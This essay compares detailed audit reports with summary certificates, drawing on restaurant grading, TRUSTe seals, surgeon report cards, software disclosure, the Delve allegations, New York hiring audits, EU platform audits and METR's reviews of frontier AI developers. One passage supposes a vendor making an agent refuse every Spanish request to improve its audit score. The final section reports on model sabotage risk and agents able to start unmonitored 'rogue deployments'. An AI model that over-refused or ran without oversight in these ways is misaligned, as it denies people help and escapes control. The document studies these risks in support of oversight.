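*Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020), which covers 336,208 inspections in Los Angeles, links inflated grades to repeated contact between inspectors and restaurateurs. AI auditors may face more pressure to be lenient, since their clients often pay them. If an auditor calls a borderline failure immaterial so that a client can keep its certificate, only readers of a control-by-control report can dispute that judgment.

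Grades can be uninformative for other reasons. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grade barely helped anyone choose. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. New York also diverted inspectors from more serious health hazards to settle disputes over grades. AI auditors could similarly spend their time arguing with vendors over pass decisions.

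Ho found no discernible fall in food-borne illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010. A later study, described in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), credited the grades with fewer salmonella cases. The article adds that 35 per cent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, but this is weak evidence, given how inspectors in Los Angeles behaved. In a survey described by Food Safety Magazine, agencies that graded restaurants reported 61 per cent fewer outbreaks on average than agencies that did not, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

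Ho recommends publishing the records behind the grades so that outsiders can check how well the inspections work. He calls this "transparency about transparency". He discovered San Diego's inflated grades and New York's inconsistent ones only because he had the individual inspection results. This is a strong argument for publishing the tests behind an AI certificate. Even if hardly any customers read them, a few researchers could find out whether the certificate meant anything.

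Customers seem to rely more on the mark than on the figures behind it. Kang, in *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception*, found that customers rated New York restaurants with an A higher for food, decor and service, and that the letter mattered more than the underlying score. Cleaner restaurants may have better service, but customers could also be crediting them for qualities that no inspector examined.

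A short mark can help readers more if it points to failures. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp. When Yelp posted hygiene scores, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. Yelp then added an alert only for restaurants with poor scores, and purchase intentions there fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one. An AI registry could likewise publish the table of results and put a plain warning at the top if an important control failed.

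### TRUSTe's seals and adverse selection

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of online privacy, and paid up to $7,999 a year for it. AI vendors' badges closely resemble this seal. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than sites without a seal.

This is a case of adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the people or companies it would least like to have. It can happen to a certificate in a few steps:

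1. Customers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, so they put some trust in the certificate.
2. A good seller with an established reputation gains little from it because customers trust that seller already.
3. A dubious seller gains much more.
4. If the certifier checks very little, the dubious seller can pass as easily as the good one.
5. Dubious sellers therefore apply more often, and the certified group becomes worse than the rest.

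Suppose there are 1,000 AI vendors, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. One in ten safe vendors applies for a certificate, compared with one in five unsafe ones. If everyone who applies passes, 90 safe and 20 unsafe vendors are certified. About 18 per cent of certified vendors are then unsafe, compared with 9 per cent of the others. The auditor has to reject half the unsafe applicants just to make the certificate neutral. If it rejects three quarters of them and passes all the safe ones, only 5 per cent of certified vendors are unsafe, and the certificate becomes useful. (The test is whether safe vendors are more likely than unsafe ones to end up with a certificate.)

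Edelman measured this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave websites single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads to look for spyware. He compared about half a million of the most visited sites:

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
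| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The result for TRUSTe held when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same finding. TRUSTe's membership also seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. But Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the comparison with other sites.

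BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than its rival TRUSTe, and Edelman concludes that its privacy seal had some value, but the evidence is weak. Three of its members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been no better than average, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-ups, the estimate instead links the seal to less trustworthy sites, though it is also too imprecise to settle the question. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones, which suggests careful certification may be hard to expand.

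TRUSTe (2006) rejected the criticism. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before getting a seal. It also said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and that one of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name had appeared on its list by mistake.

The objection about privacy is partly fair, because Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, judged sites on spam and spyware, while TRUSTe mostly checked privacy policies. But customers had no obvious reason to expect that a "trust" seal didn't cover a site's software. TRUSTe could have warned them by publishing a plain list of what it had and hadn't tested.

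In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual rechecks between 2006 and January 2013, a failure that even a very short certificate could have exposed. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recheck. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

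If every seal had shown the date of the last check, customers and journalists could have noticed the missing checks years earlier. The date of the latest test would be particularly useful on AIUC-1 certificates, which depend on regular retests. Edelman also suggested making certifiers publish the complaints they receive. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

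### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York and Pennsylvania have published more detailed information about heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared these two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They studied all elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, who had a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery. This gave them a group of patients that hospitals hadn't selected, which mattered because surgeons can choose whom to operate on.

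The report cards' one clear benefit was a better match between patients and hospitals. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But surgeons also shifted their operations towards healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards were harmful, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63 per cent of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

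A surgeon's published results can improve while patients as a whole do worse. Suppose a surgeon sees 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying in surgery and 20 very ill patients with a 10 per cent risk in surgery and a 20 per cent risk without it. If the surgeon operates on all 100, 2.8 of them will die on average. If the surgeon refuses the 20 very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8 to 1 per cent, but average deaths among all 100 rise to 4.8. Earlier studies that found great improvements in New York had mostly counted only patients who had surgery.

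Adjusting for illness may not fully prevent this, because surgeons know things about their patients that the official data leave out. Many surgeons also operate on too few patients for the figures to be reliable. One or two unlucky deaths could put a good surgeon near the bottom of the list, so even a surgeon who trusted the adjustment might avoid risky cases.

AI vendors can be selective too. A vendor that expects its filter to fail in Spanish could limit the audit to English, or make the agent refuse every request in Spanish. Its published failure rate would fall, but Spanish speakers would get an agent that is either untested in their language or refuses to help them. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the languages and prompts itself, reporting how often the agent refused harmless requests, and listing anything the vendor had removed from the audit since the previous year.

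According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), research on report cards finds both patient selection and quality improvements when results are public. Publishing figures that are harder to improve by turning people away is a better remedy than keeping the results private.

### Do published weaknesses help attackers?

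Publishing a list of failed controls gives the vendor a reason to fix them quickly, but it also gives attackers a hint about where to attack. The best evidence on both effects comes from software, where security researchers have long published flaws, sometimes before the vendor had a patch.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured how public disclosure of a software flaw affects how soon vendors patch it. They used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates reports of such flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. A vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor would otherwise have had a 2 per cent chance of finishing the patch each day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5 per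 cent and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20.

Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared flaws that became fully public with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks, which spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws came out at once, possibly because defenders were too busy to handle them all. This is a reason for AI auditors to avoid publishing all their reports on the same day.

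By a rough calculation from these results, if publication cuts the average wait for a repair from 50 days to 20, the total number of attacks before the repair will rise only if attacks become more than two and a half times as frequent. That could easily happen with a flaw that nobody else knew about and anyone could exploit, but it is much less likely with one that attackers had already found.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006) that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused a spike, which then faded. A patch can show attackers what was wrong before many customers have installed it. This is less of a problem for an AI agent that runs on the vendor's own computers, because the vendor can repair the filter for every customer at once. The risk is greater once customers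 have downloaded a model, since the developer can't make them replace it.

The software studies may overstate the danger of a control-by-control report in one respect. A software flaw is often specific enough to exploit directly, while a finding such as "the filter missed six of 50 harmful prompts that were not in English" doesn't reveal which prompts worked. But trying a harmful request in another language takes no technical skill, so an auditor should be more careful with an AI weakness that anybody could exploit after reading one sentence about it.

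### When to publish a failed control

The simplest rule would be to publish a weakness once the vendor has repaired it and the auditor has retested it. By then the information is little use to attackers, and customers can still learn how the vendor's controls failed. But if this were the only rule, a vendor could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

A fixed delay prevents this and gives the vendor a reason to work quickly before attackers learn anything. Software researchers have used such deadlines for years. CERT's traditional limit is 45 days. Under a policy from 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install it.

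An AI auditor could combine the two rules by publishing after a successful retest or after 90 days, whichever came first. If it found the weak filter on 1 March and confirmed the repair on 20 April, it could publish the full result that day. If the vendor had done nothing by 30 May, the auditor could disclose that the filter was weak outside English but still withhold the prompts. It should tell deployers in confidence at the start, because a bank can add its own filter without waiting for the vendor. If the vendor has thousands of customers, though, the warning might soon leak.

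Most exceptions don't need a publication delay. In the example with 40 controls, an attacker gains very little from learning that the vendor skipped an incident drill. The vendor could close the two departed employees' accounts within minutes, and the auditor could publish that exception the same day. Only the filter's failure justifies waiting, so the risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold the whole table.

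Annual reports already come out after a long delay (15 months in the earlier Illinois example), during which the developer can fix the weakness. A developer that still wants to redact the result should have to explain why the weakness remains, and the redaction should expire once an auditor confirms the fix.

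## Audits of software, hiring tools and online platforms in practice

Software vendors routinely send audit reports to their customers, New York City requires employers to publish summaries of their hiring tool audits, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms to publish their audit reports almost in full. All three arrangements have run long enough to show who reads the results and whether anything changes.

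### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up that investors valued at $300 million, sells software for getting through security audits, including SOC 2. A SOC 2 report normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised one in days, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

In March 2026, *Delve*, a post by the anonymous writer DeepDelver, accused the company Delve of giving customers invented evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' reports itself and passed them to audit firms that signed without checking. The post drew on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' draft reports, which Compliance Hub describes as covering SOC 2, ISO 27001 and two sets of privacy rules. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 were nearly identical and, according to WeMoral, shared the same typo.

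Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The company said it is an automation platform that gives templates to independent, accredited auditors. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Development Corporate objects that such templates don't explain why whole reports matched almost word for word.

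The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed. Some clients said they were moving to rivals. The claims against Delve are still allegations, mostly from one anonymous source. The accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified them but thought them specific enough to take seriously.

### Why didn't customers notice?

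A SOC 2 report lists the tests and results for each control, so Delve's clients were giving their own customers that level of detail. But each customer normally saw only the report on its own vendor. Suppose half of all honest reports contain no exceptions. A bank that receives one such report has no reason to be suspicious, but someone who sees ten in a row from the same auditor should be, because honest work would produce that run only about once in a thousand times.

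Some oddities were visible in a single report. A commenter in the *Delve* thread on Hacker News quoted the management's assertion for Cluely, which makes a desktop AI assistant. It had an advertising slogan, apparently pasted from a web form, in place of the system's name. A customer who read the first few pages might have doubted that the auditor had read them. Oliver thinks buyers have turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise", asking for the report only to record that they have it.

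Publishing the reports would probably have exposed their similarities much sooner, since anyone with text-comparison software could have found them in an afternoon. The similarities would still have needed interpreting, because honest auditors also reuse wording, much of it from the AICPA. Identical details that differ between real companies, such as sample sizes, dates and system names, would be more telling. Publication would not have exposed an invented board meeting, because "inspected the minutes, no exceptions noted" reads the same whether or not the minutes were real.

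Summary certificates would have hidden the problem even better. Honest ones are supposed to be nearly identical, so 494 matching certificates would not have raised suspicion. Detail makes faking harder because the faker has to invent different facts for each company.

Publishing SOC 2 reports in full could expose sensitive information. Infinity Compliance mentions that the leaked reports reportedly contained private signatures and confidential diagrams of clients' systems. Auditors could instead publish only the tables of tests and file every full report with the body that licenses them, which could compare the reports in private. Until then, a deployer can ask the auditor for the sample sizes and dates behind a few important rows. It has good reason to ask, because IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certification may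 fall on the companies that relied on it.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or screen job applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* notes that it was one of the first laws to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. The employer must have the tool audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties start at $500, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*.

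Most of these employers are deployers that buy the tool from a vendor, so the law makes them publish even though the vendor usually understands the tool better.

Few employers published anything at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit. This doesn't mean the rest broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

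The city's enforcement agency also had trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. Risk Template's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the agency had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little checking on its own initiative and didn't review the bias audits adequately. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

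A public list of employers that use such tools would have helped the students, the agency and the Comptroller more than a longer audit report.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

The main figure in a New York summary is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool picks 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The summary must give ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

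The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor one. Unlike a certificate, which gives a verdict without the results, a New York summary gives only the results. An employment lawyer may know that American regulators have traditionally treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but a job applicant probably won't.

The ratios also omit some of the most important facts about a hiring tool, including how it treats applicants by age or disability and whether it picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every group. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, even though the tool may have learned least about small groups.

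Pooling data across employers can also hide bias, and the rules sometimes let an employer rely on data from other users of the same tool. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At the first, the tool picks 500 men and 300 women. At the second, it picks 300 men and 500 women. Each employer has a ratio of 0.6 for the sex picked less often, but in the pooled data the tool picks 800 men and 800 women, which gives a ratio of 1.

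An AI safety law that required a single failure rate for a content filter could mislead in the same way. In the example with 40 controls, the filter missed 12 per cent of the 50 harmful prompts that were not in English. If the auditor had mixed those prompts with 950 harmful prompts in English and the filter had stopped all the English ones, the published rate would have been 0.6 per cent.

### How the EU audits large platforms

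Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor works at the level of reasonable assurance and reaches a separate conclusion on each applicable duty, such as explaining decisions to remove posts, assessing risks to society and protecting children. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) counts between 32 and 87 applicable duties for each of the first 19 services.

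The Act allows three audit opinions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the benchmark the platform used. "Negative" means it did not comply. Unless the opinion is "positive" without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. The platform must then write an implementation report explaining what it has done or why it refuses to act.

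The platform publishes both reports. It may remove confidential information or details that would create a security risk, but the European Commission and the national regulator still get the complete text and the platform's reasons for removing anything.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions in the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
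|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are nearly useless for telling platforms apart. In 2025, 19 services got a negative opinion, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. The auditor gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The opinions are this severe mostly because the Commission's rules make the whole opinion negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform with 60 duties and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each would have only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding a negative opinion.

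The AI vendor with 40 controls, which got a favourable opinion under the accounting standards, would get a negative one under this rule if the auditor treated even one of its three exceptions as a breach. A reader who sees only the opinion would need to know which rule the auditor applied.

The conclusions on single duties are much more informative than the overall opinions, which do not show that negative conclusions almost halved in a year. The conclusions on single duties also show where platforms struggle. In 2025, platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content and how to challenge the decision, with 43 per cent of services failing this duty.

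Some of the improvement may not be real, because the two rounds cover different services and KPMG's percentages for individual duties exclude cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG also audits several of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

### Can readers compare the reports?

Specialists disagree about how many duties the services failed in the first 19 reports. Zornetta's table lists eleven services with no failed duties, while KPMG found only one, Wikipedia. She counts about 3 per cent of the duties with a clear result as failures, compared with KPMG's 11 per cent. KPMG's count is probably the better guide to what auditors formally decided, because Zornetta's categories include "partly compliant", which isn't one of the Act's conclusions. If specialists get such different totals from the same documents, an ordinary reader is unlikely to count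 the failures correctly.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. This may be partly because its auditor graded whole articles of the Act instead of single duties. KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

Platforms define many of the Digital Services Act's vague terms themselves. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's criteria for auditing Facebook consisted of the text of the law plus, where available, the managers' own definitions. Facebook defines a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. An auditor could therefore pass Facebook for taking 60 hours but fail another platform that set a 24-hour limit and took 30.

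EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on what the law means. Holznagel rightly argues that an auditor who accepts the platform's reading of the law checks compliance with the platform's rules and not with the DSA. Auditors of AI developers in Illinois will face the same problem. Zornetta seems to go too far in calling reasonable assurance "effectively impossible" without shared benchmarks. An auditor can be quite sure that Facebook meets its 72-hour target, but that target may be too easy.

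Publication at least lets outsiders see the standard used. Holznagel considers the platforms' internal definitions among the most useful parts of the reports. Readers learned, for example, that Facebook starts restricting users who post illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and that the first restriction lasts 24 hours.

The reports disclose less about the tests. To check whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and found that Facebook had sent a receipt. Accountants often test an automatic control once, on the theory that software does the same thing every time. One test may be enough for a receipt, but it would be a poor way to test an AI filter, which may block one harmful prompt and let the next one through.

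EY, KPMG and Deloitte gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, though recommending posts is much of what a social media platform does. Holznagel calls this a "white flag". The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the first audit reports lacked specifics on data, metrics and methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and finds their methods and technical depth inconsistent. An auditor of an AI company could likewise pass every written policy but give no opinion on the model, and a certificate would probably not mention that disclaimer.

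According to Deloitte, these reports run from 109 to 350 pages each and almost 3,000 in total. Holznagel found them easier to read than their length suggests because they are so repetitive, which also suggests that many pages could be cut. The formats are slowly improving. In 2025 most auditors included one table with the conclusion on every duty, which few had done the year before.

### Auditors who reach no conclusion

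Most auditors decline to reach a conclusion on any duty over which the Commission is already investigating the platform. This leaves the largest gaps in the reports where readers most want an answer. EY skipped 14 duties for Facebook for this reason, including those on protecting minors and assessing risks to society. An industry group of accounting firms recommended the practice, arguing that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in the Act, which lets platforms redact sensitive results but doesn't let auditors skip the work.

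X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the recommendation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI gave X the only negative conclusions in that round on managing risks to society. For example, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. In 2025 X received no negative conclusions on any individual duty.

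A company may replace a critical auditor for reasons other than the criticism. FTI was also not strict about everything. Zornetta notes that FTI found X complied with the duty to give researchers access to public data while the Commission was accusing X of breaching it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including that one.

Outsiders could follow all of this only because the reports give a conclusion for each duty and name the auditor. With summary certificates, they would have seen X receive one negative overall opinion and then another, and the change of auditor would have looked routine.

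Two rules could limit the damage in AI audits. One would require a developer that changes auditors to publish the outgoing auditor's explanation, as listed companies in some countries do. The other would require auditors to report their tests and results even when they decline to reach a conclusion on a control, so that readers could judge for themselves.

### Who read the reports and what changed

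| | Main readers | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 reports from Delve's clients | Single customers, then an anonymous writer with a leak | 493 of 494 nearly identical | Y Combinator cut ties, a class action, some clients left |
| New York bias audits | Researchers and state auditors | Few summaries posted, weak enforcement | City agreed to most recommendations |
| DSA audits | Regulators, researchers, journalists and audit firms | Failures by duty, skipped duties, lenient definitions | Fewer negative conclusions, but some open refusals |

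The DSA audits have had the most readers. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that over the first year the Commission and national regulators searched the risk assessments and audits for recurring risks. Researchers have compared platforms on narrow questions. For example, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the labelling of influencers' paid posts. KPMG and Deloitte compiled benchmarks that platforms can use to see how their rivals did. All of these readers are specialists who looked for patterns across many reports.

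The effect on platforms is less clear. A Commission official told MLex that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves. The Commission helped write the rules for these audits and has a reason to call them a success. Albert thinks the audits have so far added very little on risks to society. Both could be right, because it is much easier to publish a missing summary of the terms of service than to redesign a recommendation system.

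A platform can refuse to change even after publicly failing an audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how, in the newest round, from late 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again declined to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument. The disagreement is now on record, and the Commission can decide whether to act. Some platforms have yet to publish, so there are no reliable totals for 2026.

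Scott and Jahangir also built a public library of the reports that an AI assistant can search, with each answer linked to its source page. This weakens the objection that nobody will read hundreds of pages, since a parent could now ask what an auditor found about children on one platform. However, the search matches only exact words and can misread tables, where auditors put most of their results. AI auditors could avoid the problem with tables by publishing the table of controls as a data file.

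The DSA's audit rules will soon apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The first public audit may not appear until early 2028. Although it will cover the DSA's duties rather than the catastrophic risks that Illinois regulates, it will have to give a conclusion on each duty.

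## What reviews of frontier AI developers have disclosed

The Illinois audit rule doesn't take effect until 2028, so the largest AI developers still negotiate with outside reviewers over what those reviewers may see and publish. METR, the non-profit group that tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, has reviewed several developers since 2025 and usually explains the terms it worked under. Its reviews cover catastrophic risks, not everyday failures such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong balance, but they are a good record of what companies remove from outside reviewers' reports and why.

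### Anthropic's pilot review in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, the version with its planned redactions, and answers to further questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

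Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of its internal research. METR accepted Anthropic's two reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and thought that publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety and might even have done some harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in place, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete.

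Only two of the redacted items affected METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, but suggested telling readers that the information had been shared with METR, which Anthropic did. Readers knew that part of the case rested on a compute estimate that they couldn't see and METR couldn't directly verify.

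METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the model's test results would be misleading. METR published the checklist but wasn't able to publish the answers, though it disclosed that one had changed. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After investigating further at METR's request, Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR had hoped to check the answers by interviewing staff, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. A one-line statement that Anthropic had completed the checklist would have left out all of these details.

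An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. METR gave the earlier counts in a footnote, whereas an AIUC-1 certificate includes no such history.

### Objections that Anthropic answered in private

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and given a reason for each in a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks these reasons. Anthropic had labelled four redactions "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of them contained commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security".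 METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

These complaints are minor, but the Illinois law will not require anyone to check such labels before publication. An auditor who has already read the redacted passages could check the labels in an hour or two.

The private correspondence left a larger gap. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have made each answer public. When an answer resolved one of METR's objections, METR kept the objection in its review and marked it "Issue resolved by private correspondence", so readers can see that METR was satisfied but not why. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis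 of the cause, then withdrew the objection after receiving some information about the cause.

Sometimes METR could say more. For example, it disclosed that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4 per cent of them, and that a basic human check of those environments had substantially reduced METR's concern. Readers can judge that explanation without seeing trade secrets.

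Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review. METR then wrote a second review, which dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommends the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it (METR, 2026). AI auditors could likewise publish a failed control's first result next to its retest.

### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

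Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agrees with this conclusion but finds the report's evidence "inadequate to establish" it.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely".

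Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, after following up with five employees who had first answered differently. METR (2026) explains in its summary that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from an updated version of its own review.

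METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside Anthropic's original report, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports of such automation during the months the public had used Opus 4.6. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

A summary certificate would have omitted this distinction. "An independent reviewer agrees that the risk is very low" would have been true, but most readers would have taken it as an endorsement of Anthropic's evidence. The difference matters most for the next model, which will not have had months of public use when it is released. If Anthropic relied on a similar survey for that model, the same reviewer might well reach the opposite conclusion.

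### Four companies and a silent exit

Also in May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on how four companies used AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

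The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. However, any company could have left the project without public notice before it approved the disclosures.

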